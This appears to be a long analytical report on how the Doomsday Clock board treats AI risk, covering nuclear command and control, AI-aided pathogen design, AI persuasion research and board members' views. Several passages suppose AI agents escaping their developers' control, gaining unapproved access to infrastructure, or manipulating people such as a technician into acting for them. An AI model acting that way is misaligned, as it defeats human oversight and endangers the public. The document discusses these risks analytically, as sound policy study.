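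When Kevin Frazier and colleagues put the complaint about distraction to Holz in December 2024, he answered that nobody has to choose just one disaster to work on. He said that some of the scientists who expected the more worrying developments within a few years were "very mainstream" and knew the technology well. He also said that earlier forecasts had done badly, and he thought a poll taken a few years before ChatGPT would have put its abilities decades away.

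The Bulletin's magazine has presented both views. Its news story on the extinction statement, by Sara Goudarzi, cited Bender's attack. In July 2024 it published an essay by Jack Kelly, who argued that the most common reasons people gave in a survey for not making AI extinction risk a global priority were wrong. *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 15, 2024* (2024), the local peace group CND Salisbury's copy of the Bulletin's newsletter, lists the essay with its summary.

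### The argument from physical links

The board never set out its own argument in steps, but the texts of 2024 and 2025 support this reconstruction:

1. AI can do physical harm only through a device that acts on the world or through decisions that people make.
2. People choose whether to create such links.
3. The danger therefore lies in the system that AI is connected to, or in the choice to connect it, and not in AI itself.

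The claim that AI needs a device or a person to do physical harm is hard to deny, since a language model on a disconnected computer cannot injure anyone if nobody reads its output. But when the board added human decisions to the claim in 2025, it became harder to refute and less useful. The original version mentioned only devices, so it left out AI that does harm by misleading people, although the board warned about that in its next paragraph. The wider version covers this, as well as an AI system that persuades a technician to open a valve or pays a stranger to collect a parcel. If any device or person can be the link, the need for one offers little reassurance, because both are so common.

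People choose some kinds of links between AI and other threats more clearly than others. Nuclear launch is the strongest example for the board's view that people choose them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) recounts that in November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The two governments could make that commitment because someone has to decide to connect AI to a launch system, and someone else can refuse.

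Even in nuclear forces, AI can gain influence without anyone deciding to put it in control. In 2025 and 2026, the board cited the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might become part of the systems that support it. In 2026 the board added that "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems", whose workings their users cannot inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human in the loop. Such dependence builds up through many small decisions to trust the software. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican warned in July 2026 that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions.

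Software agents are a harder case for the board. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. By 2026 businesses were running agents on live computer systems, so many models were already connected to the outside world. The person who gives an agent a browser does so deliberately, but without considering everything the browser can reach. People put much of that online years earlier, without AI agents in mind. The board had warned in 2018 about the hacking of the Internet of Things.

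An agent might also gain access to a system that nobody chose to connect it to. The Lancet Commission thought loss of control most dangerous if agents "autonomously gain access to financial networks, key infrastructure, or physical tools". For example, an agent could get into a power company's network through a flaw in the company's software, without the company choosing to let it in. Arguably, people chose to build the agent, put the power station online and leave the flaw unrepaired, but different people made these choices at different times, and none of them chose to put AI in control of the electricity supply.

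Shapira's precedent was the Morris worm of the 1980s, a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers because its author had made a mistake in the part meant to limit its spread. By the time he noticed, he could no longer stop it. The worm supports only one half of the argument about misalignment, that software can escape its maker's control through an ordinary error, because the worm killed no one and had no further aim. When Shapira described a modern version, Holz agreed that it was a concern but said he was "more fuzzy" about what would follow.

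The argument may also exclude threats that the Bulletin recognizes. A nuclear warhead in a bunker can't destroy a city without a missile or an aircraft to deliver it and a person to order its use, so by the board's reasoning the threat would come from the missile or the order, not the warhead. Nobody at the Bulletin accepts that conclusion, although every use of a nuclear weapon so far has required a human decision. Likewise, mirror life can do no harm unless scientists choose to make it, yet the board treated it as potentially existential.

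A warhead contains its own destructive power and has no other purpose, whereas an AI model contains no explosive and mostly does harmless work. A defender of the board could point to this difference, and it explains why the launch-button sentence sounds right. But a leader has no explosive power either, so the difference makes AI look more like a person with authority over the weapons than like a harmless tool. Holz told Shapira that a number of individuals can each end civilization within an hour if they decide to, with no checks and balances, and he counted this as part of the nuclear danger. If an unstable leader with sole authority to launch is dangerous, so is an unreliable AI system in the same position.

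The phrase "on its own" also has two meanings in this debate. If it means without any device or person to act through, the board is right that AI poses no existential threat, but nobody claims otherwise. The researchers who worry about misalignment mean that AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it or deciding to give AI the means. To answer them, the board would have to show more than AI's need for physical links. It would have to argue that such systems will not be capable enough to obtain the means, or that they will stay under human control.

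The argument is much better as advice, because people can use it to see where to intervene before anyone has settled how dangerous AI is. A government that keeps AI out of launch decisions is safer from faulty AI whether or not misalignment turns out to be a serious problem.

### Nuclear weapons or AI?

The launch-button example raises the question of which threat a disaster counts under when several contributed to it. Suppose a military connects a chatbot to its launch system, the chatbot produces a false warning of attack and then an order to fire, and a nuclear war follows. In 2024 the board answered that the threat came from nuclear weapons. This identifies the proximate cause, since the weapons would kill people through blast, fire, radiation and the resulting famine.

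Another test is whether each factor was necessary for the disaster. All three were. The faulty order would have done nothing without the warheads, nobody would have given it, at least on that day, without the chatbot, and the chatbot could not have given it if officials had not approved the connection. The test therefore cannot support the board's "not AI". It would rule out the chatbot as a cause only if the war would have happened anyway, for instance because a president was about to give the same order.

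Two years later, Holz gave Shapira the same example, in which an AI system with full control of nuclear weapons "hallucinates something" and ends civilization. This time he asked whether the cause was nuclear weapons or AI, and left the question open. The same problem arises with climate change if warming leads to a war over water, and for that case he suggested comparing a world with the threat to a world without it. By this test, the threat matters if it clearly raises the chance of catastrophe, even if something else directly causes the deaths.

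Suppose the chance of nuclear war over some period is 10 percent without AI in command systems and 12 percent with it. Removing AI from those systems would lower the risk by 2 points, and removing all nuclear weapons would lower it by 12. These reductions add up to 14 points, more than the whole risk, because the extra 2 points require both AI and nuclear weapons and are therefore counted twice. No way of dividing those 2 points between AI and nuclear weapons is correct. Holz has been trying to write an equation for the overall risk, and he told Shapira that even mild interactions between threats change the result radically.

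The Lancet Commission's categories overlap in the same way. Common Dreams reports that the commission listed autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI, and "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" among the ways a nuclear conflict could start. Both entries are reasonable, but a reader who added the two risks together would count some of the same wars twice.

Whether a disaster is attributed to AI or to its proximate cause hardly affects the Clock's time, because the board sets one time for all threats and a nuclear war is equally bad whether or not it is classed as an AI disaster. The choice does greatly affect what readers learn about AI. If disasters are attributed only to their proximate causes, AI will almost never be listed as a cause, since it would nearly always do harm through weapons, diseases or people. The board does not apply that rule to disinformation. At a public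 event in Chicago in February 2024, Holz called misinformation and disinformation an existential threat but explained that he did not mean social media would wipe out humanity directly, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. If an indirect threat can be existential, AI could be one too.

### What board members and Bulletin leaders have said

Members have expressed a wider range of opinion in their remarks than in the statements, and their views have shifted somewhat over time. In June 2023, Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review that scientists and policy experts disagreed greatly about whether, and how soon, anyone would build a machine superintelligence, and that the board had discussed these differences. A month earlier, Bronson had co-written a *Newsweek* article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century".

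By February 2024, Bronson's public position was more cautious than that headline. At the Chicago event, Bronson said the board was "not yet convinced" that AI was existential, or that it was anything more than a tool that people still controlled. But AI's leading developers were warning about their own invention, and the Bulletin found this familiar and thought it should listen. Holz agreed at the time that AI was not a current existential threat, because its level of danger was so uncertain. The previous month, Hinton had spoken by video to "Are We Doomed?", the course Holz teaches at the University of Chicago. In a *New Yorker* article about the course, also titled *Are We Doomed?*, Galchen (2024) described Hinton as apparently certain that everything would soon go terribly wrong.

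Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, has concentrated on what people do with AI, and his published work comes closest of any board member's to the argument that AI is dangerous through its links to other threats. In January 2024, Chen and Tseng interviewed him for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus under the headline *AI Disinformation Is Existential Threat, Doomsday Clock Scientist Warns*, which places the danger in AI's effect on human judgment. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes human control over nuclear decisions the first of five principles, but it also argues that some of the risks of using AI in nuclear forces come from machine learning itself. That argument complicates the phrase "bad human decisions", because a careful official could still choose a system with faults that careful use does not remove.

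Lin took the same approach in November 2025 at a meeting of Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear disarmament. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), the slides for the talk, lists six areas of research, including the use of AI by a country itself, by its adversaries and by its allies. The talk concentrated on the risks from a country's own use. None of the six areas is about an AI system acting against everyone's wishes, though a talk about military policy might leave that out even if the speaker took it seriously.

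The Bulletin featured the subject prominently at its annual event for supporters, Conversations Before Midnight, on November 12, 2025, the month when the board usually decides the time. Bell and Mecklin held conversations with two AI experts, Jaan Tallinn and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, according to CND Salisbury's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, December 22nd 2025* (2025). Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a leading funder of work on existential risk, helped found the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, where he founded a group that does basic research on AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conversations Before* page. The statement that followed in January does not discuss whether AI could be an existential threat by itself.

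Tallinn's institute also funds *The AI Power Trip*, a year-long journalism series that the Bulletin announced in CND Salisbury's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, October 6, 2025 The AI Power Trip* (2025). The announced subject is how the people and organizations developing AI are gaining control over governance, information, energy and the military. That is closer to the present harms Bender wanted people to discuss than to a machine escaping control.

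Holz's interview with Shapira contains the clearest evidence that the statements understate at least one member's concern. Shapira asked him how likely humanity was to lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050. Holz said about 10 or 20 percent, with large uncertainties, and accepted that the figure might need to be much higher. He gave this as his personal view and left open exactly what would go wrong afterward. Shapira later described the figure as the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone. This is a stronger claim than Holz had made, but he did not correct it.

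Shapira complained that nobody could learn this from the Clock statement. Holz replied that the board does discuss misalignment and that "we may not explicitly list it, but it's definitely one of the reasons" for its growing concern about AI. He said he has such problems in mind when he reads the statement's calls for regulation and guardrails, but other readers have no way of knowing that. In the 2026 main statement, the board proposes two measures on AI, guidelines for its military use and cooperation to keep it from creating biological threats. Neither would do much about a civilian system that escaped its developer's control, though the board also criticized the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety.

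Holz said the gap exists because the Bulletin publishes one number, which leaves little room for nuance, and because it tries to assess the past year more than to predict. He considered nuclear risk easier to estimate because it has a history, while a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI. These reasons would justify giving AI less weight in setting the Clock, but they do less to explain why the longer technology section covers deepfakes and missile defense without mentioning misalignment.

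Another member, Jon Wolfsthal, the director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, also takes the danger seriously. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity, and urged governments to act together. Holz said that he basically agreed and that this was consistent with the Clock statement. The call for governments to act is consistent with the statement, but the statement does not suggest that annihilation is nearly certain. Holz's own estimate does not suggest this either, but it is not directly comparable with the book's claim, because the book is about what would happen if someone built superhuman AI, while Holz's figure allows for the chance that nobody will by 2050.

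Holz told Shapira that he would reread the statement. He expects that the board will probably be more specific in future years about the different dangers it associates with AI.

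## How the statements say AI worsens nuclear, biological and information dangers

Most of what the board has written about AI since 2024 concerns its effect on other dangers. AI could make a nuclear war more likely, help someone make a biological weapon, or spread so much false information that governments can no longer deal with any major threat. In 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used the term "threat multiplier" only for false information and conspiracy theories, which AI was making easier to spread and harder to detect, but the term also fits AI's role in most of what the board has written about weapons and AI.

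### AI in nuclear command and control

The board's concern about nuclear weapons depends on a chain of four steps, although the board does not set them all out:

1. A military uses AI to interpret data from its early-warning satellites and radars, or to advise its leaders.
2. Officers and leaders come to depend on conclusions whose reasoning they cannot inspect.
3. AI also speeds up the crisis, which leaves them less time to question an alarm.
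4. A leader acts on a false alarm or bad advice and orders a nuclear strike.

The 2026 technology section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), describes AI as fairly harmless in logistics and planning but potentially a problem in command and control, especially in decisions to use weapons. It does not discuss time pressure, which most outside experts treat as central. The section on nuclear weapons, the Bulletin's *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), mentions AI only once, as an example of the races among the major powers.

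The board's main evidence is a remark by the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, that AI might come to support nuclear decisions. The board used identical words in 2025 and 2026 to call the remark recent, and did not name the commander or the occasion. Its paraphrase resembles a speech General Anthony Cotton gave in Omaha in October 2024.

If that speech was the source, the board understated it. Cotton (2024), in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, said that his command was already developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex, time-sensitive situations, but insisted that AI must never make the decisions. He also called for research into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another, and into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". This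 request supports the board's concern better than the sentence the board used, because it shows that the commander thought the risks were not yet understood. The speech was 15 months old by January 2026.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has described similar plans. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he expects AI to detect signs of change long before a human analyst could, which would give leaders more warning. He also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions.

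Experts disagree about how much AI nuclear forces already use. Participants at a 2025 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News about a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, describes AI's role as limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its command systems.

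Some of this disagreement is about what counts as AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades, which is true if AI includes older software that sorts radar signals. Shanahan was presumably thinking of newer systems that learn from data. But his sentence is still hard to reconcile with Cotton's speech, unless tools that advise leaders fall outside the formal command system.

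There is less public evidence about other countries. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports. It found signs of AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, and in American maintenance, planning and stockpile management. Indian officials had published little about any nuclear use. Because governments say so little, much of the survey concerns what they may be using.

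### The claim about Russia

In 2025 the board also wrote that, "according to public statements", Russia was planning to use AI in its nuclear command and control. It gave no source, and it left the claim out of its 2026 statement without explanation.

The available evidence is mostly indirect. Fox News reported that, according to Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, officials in Moscow had repeatedly described AI as a tool for analyzing data and making decisions. Bendett concluded from this that nuclear forces would be part of the effort. His conclusion is reasonable, but it is an inference from general remarks, not a plan Russia has announced. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) reported that Russia was developing AI for its S-500 air-defense system, to assess a possible ballistic missile attack and predict the damage.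 That is close to early warning, but the S-500 shoots missiles down and does not launch nuclear ones. A Russian defense expert quoted in the article expected the industry to use AI in fast systems "where errors are not so critical", a description that does not fit nuclear command.

Russia has a history of automating nuclear retaliation. Perimeter, a Soviet system that still works, was built to make a counterstrike possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. But one passage collected in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a 2023 survey from the European Leadership Network, describes a case in which equipment detected a missile launch and personnel then decided whether the detection was valid. More recently, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that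 Russia no longer gave priority to a single, comprehensive automated command system, though it covers conventional war. The board's claim may well be true, but the board should have cited a source for it.

### Why a human decision may not be enough

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a person should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan objects that this decision comes at the end of a long process. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks also feed into the process. A president could therefore decide freely but rely on information that AI had distorted, without knowing that AI was involved.

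Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders under pressure may receive a list of options generated by an algorithm, and that if the list omits a phone call to the other side, the leader may not think of it either. Kimball called keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient.

Both authors also cite automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion over one's own judgment. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* retells the story of the usual counterexample, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 his early-warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov was supposed to report the warning to his superiors at once, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. But the system was new and he did not trust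 it, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. An officer whose AI system had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it.

People do not always defer to machines, however. In a workshop described in the European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, AI sometimes reinforced participants' overconfidence and sometimes exposed their hidden assumptions. Participants tended to trust it when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it did not. A workshop can't reproduce the fear of a real crisis, but if leaders behaved the same way, AI would be unlikely to correct one who wrongly expected an attack, because that leader would accept its alarms and reject its reassurances.

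SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that governments have no shared definitions of "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". The 2022 American policy is broader than most, because it promises human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. If officials applied this strictly, it would also cover warning data. China affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024, but Saalman found that its 2025 white paper on arms control had returned to vaguer language about "relevant weapon systems".

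Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since made similar promises. After they met in September 2026, the Chinese government said they had agreed that AI must stay under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that at a meeting in Shenzhen they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. Keeping a human in charge of decisions also doesn't settle what information that person sees.

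### Military AI outside nuclear forces

AI could help start a nuclear war even if no country used it in its nuclear forces, a possibility SIPRI (2025) examined in a paper on conventional military AI. Many conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. The United States, for example, uses the same satellites to detect conventional and nuclear attacks. If an enemy used AI to carry out a cyberattack on one of these satellites during a conventional war, American leaders might think the enemy was trying to keep them from detecting a coming nuclear strike.

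The AI in this example works as intended. It would also be working as intended in the case that worries Shanahan, in which AI might become good enough to track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Countries rely on these weapons surviving a first strike, so a country that feared losing them might be tempted to fire early. More accurate AI would not remove this danger and could increase it.

AI could also make it harder to tell who ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a scenario from American and Chinese experts in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference or had lost control of its own software.

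In 2024 and 2025, the board's main concern about AI in conventional war was lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 it also cited reports that AI was helping to aim weapons in Ukraine and that Israel had used an AI system to draw up lists of targets in Gaza. In 2026 it dropped these examples and wrote more generally that the United States, Russia and China were bringing AI into all parts of their militaries.

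A much larger example followed within weeks, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. The Straits Times reported that China's minister of state security has cited the AI-directed strikes in this war as a sign that AI now has a key role on the battlefield.

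The war is good evidence that AI can increase the pace of military decisions. At more than 1,000 targets a day, officers have little time to check each one. If the reports about Minab are correct, people also relied on AI when they had reason to doubt the information. But a nuclear launch is a single decision that a country's leader makes under special procedures, so errors in routine targeting do not show how often errors would get past those procedures. The more direct danger is that a fast conventional campaign hits something connected to an enemy's nuclear forces. Kimball wrote that India attacked such a site during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

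### Could better warning data prevent a nuclear war?

The strongest objection to the claim that AI increases nuclear danger is that it might remove more errors than it adds. People and older machines have made serious mistakes without it, including one in 1983. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) accepted that cautious use could improve intelligence and leaders' understanding of events, but also warned of significant risks. Some Chinese experts are more optimistic. Saalman cites an argument from a 2018 Tsinghua University report that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University similarly argued that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgment.

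Whether better warning data reduces the danger depends on how people respond to it. In an invented example, a warning system produces 10 false alarms in a decade and officers recognize 99 percent of them as false, so on average 0.1 get through. AI then halves the number of false alarms to 5, but the officers trust the new system more and recognize only 95 percent. An average of 0.25 now get through, so the danger is greater even though the system is more accurate. In this example, AI reduces the danger only if officers still recognize more than 98 percent of false alarms. Evidence about a machine's accuracy is therefore not enough to show whether it reduces the danger.

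If AI detects a possible attack earlier, leaders can use the extra minutes to check it, as Correll suggested. They can also use AI to respond sooner, and Cotton described "faster and better decisions" as a military advantage. Shanahan accepted that AI could improve early warning but thought the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement, probably outweighed the benefits. The optimists and the board could therefore both be right about different uses of AI.

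### AI and biological weapons

In the biological case, AI first helps a person or government design a harmful organism or obtain a known one. They must then be able to make and release it, and it must spread faster than doctors and public health agencies can respond.

In 2025 the board wrote that advances in AI had raised the risk that terrorists or countries might gain the ability to design biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. In the 2026 main statement, the Bulletin described the threat as "the potential for the AI-aided design of new pathogens" against which humans have no effective defenses. The newer wording describes much the same harm but doesn't mention terrorists or countries, so it could also cover a researcher who made a dangerous pathogen with no intention of using it as a weapon.

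In the 2026 edition, the board was more tentative about AI's biological risks in the technology section than in the biology section. In the technology section, it wrote only that "some researchers are concerned" about the design of new pathogens. In the biology section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026), it concluded that the risk of harm from the misuse of AI tools had risen over the past year. It argued that these tools had few safeguards, that attackers would benefit greatly from surprise, and that companies had little incentive to prioritize safety.

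The biology section also describes a second danger, omitted from the main statement, that AI could make it easier to obtain biological agents that people have already developed. Specialized design tools would mainly help experts make something new, and perhaps worse than anything in nature, while a chatbot that explains existing knowledge would mainly help people with less training, so it could increase the number of possible attackers.

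The board called AI-aided design "a different sort of biological threat" from mirror life, and its account of mirror life does not depend on AI. Scientists have proposed making mirror cells mainly out of curiosity. The board's phrase about a potential threat to "all life on Earth" refers to mirror life, not AI.

As evidence of rapid progress, the board cited AI models that can design working viruses. It did not name the research, but the description fits work that scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in September 2025. They used AI to design complete viral genomes, and some of the resulting viruses functioned and reproduced. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the model's developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The research therefore doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a human disease.

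Companies that make DNA to order use software to check what their customers request. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that this software could miss harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After its developers improved it, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they did not test whether the designs were dangerous.

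The board's complaint about safeguards is also too broad, because it does not fit the best-known chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened the protections on their leading models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The board may have had in mind the many specialized tools that researchers share freely, which these measures do not cover. The companies' reason for acting also supports the board's general concern.

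The main reason for doubt is that someone with a design still has to make the organism, keep it alive, and find out whether it behaves as predicted, which takes equipment and practical skill. States with biological weapons programs have both, but they also have reason to fear an epidemic that could reach their own people. Terrorists may care less about that, but few of them have the skills. This lack of skill is a reason to think the danger is smaller today, but later AI models may gradually reduce the obstacle by guiding people through laboratory work.

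The board's most urgent biological concern was the rapid decline of public health services in the United States, not AI. A country that notices outbreaks late and has fewer stockpiled treatments is more vulnerable to any new disease, whether it comes from AI, an ordinary laboratory or birds.

### AI and false information

The board's argument about information is the broadest of the three and extends its 2019 argument about information warfare. The board argues that AI makes false text, images and video cheaper to produce and more convincing. People then come to believe falsehoods or stop believing anything, which makes reasoned debate about every other threat even harder.

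The board has made this argument about AI every year since 2024, with growing confidence. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024), it wrote that AI's corruption of information "may be an important factor" in preventing the world from dealing with other threats, and it repeated this cautious wording in 2025. In 2026 it wrote that such distortion "will likely remain an important obstacle", as if the effect were already established. It also went from saying that deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) "could" have important effects to saying that they "will" unless governments introduce controls.

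The board mostly cited evidence of people making or spreading falsehoods. In 2025 it pointed to reports of Chinese and Russian campaigns to influence the 2024 American elections. In 2026 it added that President Trump had shared AI-generated videos promoting "medbeds", imaginary healing machines from a conspiracy theory. These examples show that powerful people use AI to deceive, but not how many others believed the material or what they did as a result.

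In an experiment published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025, Soubhik Barari and colleagues showed Americans a deepfake of a politician in a scandal that had never happened. Nearly half believed it, but about as many believed the same false story when they read it as a headline or heard it as an audio recording.

Conversation with AI seems to be more persuasive. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale of support, several times the effect measured for television advertisements. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

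Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes AI persuasive in three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, with almost 77,000 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Adapting the message to each person mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This last result supports the board, because it suggests that people who build AI systems to persuade will tend to produce more false claims, perhaps without meaning to.

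The same ability can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The experiments show that AI can change beliefs in either direction, but not which direction will prevail when many people with different aims use it at once. The participants had agreed to read what the chatbot wrote, whereas voters can ignore political messages and hear from the other side.

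The last step in the board's argument, that governments would deal with major threats better if there were less AI-generated falsehood, is the hardest to test and the most doubtful. Often the obstacle is something else. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. The leaders disagreed about their interests, and better-informed voters might not have changed that. Climate policy was also inadequate for decades before deepfakes existed.

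One possible defense of the board is that agreements between rivals depend on facts both sides accept. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the declaration adopted at the Vatican in July, argues that countries cannot trust each other without shared facts, and cannot negotiate or verify an agreement without trust. This is plausible, particularly for verification, because a government that can dismiss a satellite photograph as a fake can easily deny a violation. But the argument concerns what might happen, and the board presented the effect in 2026 as already under way.

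### Which of these could end in catastrophe?

AI in nuclear command or conventional war could lead directly to catastrophe. The warheads already exist, some can be launched within minutes, and a single wrong decision could be enough. Of the three chains, this one requires the fewest new developments. However, a false alarm has to get past several people who know what is at stake, and so far people have caught every false alarm that could have started a war.

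AI-aided biology could also cause a catastrophe, but only if someone turned a design into an organism that spread widely, so the danger is less immediate than the nuclear one. It is also less clearly a case of threat multiplication, because a pathogen that nobody could have designed without AI would be a new danger. Bad advice from AI in a nuclear crisis adds to an existing danger, and the added danger would disappear if the weapons did.

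False information would mainly make disasters harder to prevent, and it does not usually kill large numbers of people by itself. It could hinder efforts against every threat at once, including AI, so even a small effect could matter a great deal. That effect would be very hard to measure, because nobody can observe the agreements that governments would otherwise have reached.

The exception is a falsehood that reaches a leader during a crisis. The board noted that disinformation campaigns accompanied the 88-hour conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, though it did not attribute them to AI. Shanahan warned that an adversary could fake a recording of a political or military leader in such a crisis. If the other side believed it had heard an order to attack, it might have only minutes to find out that the recording was fake.

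## How much weight the statements give AI against nuclear weapons

The Bulletin has never published weights for the threats behind the Clock and may not have any, since the board uses no formula. Readers can only infer how much AI counts from the reasons the board gives for moving the hand, the order and space it gives each threat, the actions it asks for, and the expertise of its members. All of this evidence puts nuclear weapons ahead of AI, without showing by how much. The board's stated reasons are the best guide, and paragraph or word counts are the worst.

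### The reasons given for each move

From 2015 to 2026, the board never gave AI as the main reason for moving the hand. The table lists the seven moves and also includes 2024, when the hand stayed still after a year of rapid progress in AI.

| Year | Change | Main reasons the board gave | Where AI came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 minutes closer | Climate change; size and modernization of nuclear arsenals | Discussed, but not a reason for the move |
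| 2017 | 30 seconds closer | Greater overall danger, including apparent Russian interference in the US election | Autonomous machines as a risk for coming decades |
| 2018 | 30 seconds closer | North Korea and other nuclear risks; climate change; breakdown of international order | Autonomous weapons, near the end |
| 2020 | 20 seconds closer | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare | Absent from the Bulletin's summary of its reasons |
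| 2023 | 10 seconds closer | Mostly the war in Ukraine | Absent from the press release |
| 2024 | None | Continuing nuclear, climate and technological dangers | Generative AI the year's leading technology development |
| 2025 | 1 second closer | Leaders' failure to change course | One of several factors |
| 2026 | 4 seconds closer | Great-power rivalry; failure of leadership | A "potential threat" on the list of dangers |

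The clearest ranking dates from 2018, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the greatest risks of the previous year "arose in the nuclear realm". North Korea had tested what experts judged to be a true hydrogen bomb, as well as a missile with a range of more than 8,000 kilometers. The board added that the danger from climate change might "seem less immediate". In its opening summary, the board then discussed the use of information technology against elections and did not mention AI. But the board was ranking the risks of one year, and it might have ranked them differently if North Korea had tested fewer weapons, even with the same view of nuclear weapons in general.

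The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) attributed that year's move "largely but not exclusively" to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its technology items covered disinformation, Chinese surveillance and Russian threats against satellites, but not AI. This omission is weak evidence of how the board would weigh AI today, because the board usually decides the time in November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

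### Why the unchanged time of 2024 proves little

January 2024 looks like a better test of how much weight the board gives AI. The board called generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology, yet left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight. If it gave AI about as much weight as nuclear weapons, that development should arguably have moved the Clock. The decision therefore suggests that the board did not give rapid progress in AI much weight by itself.

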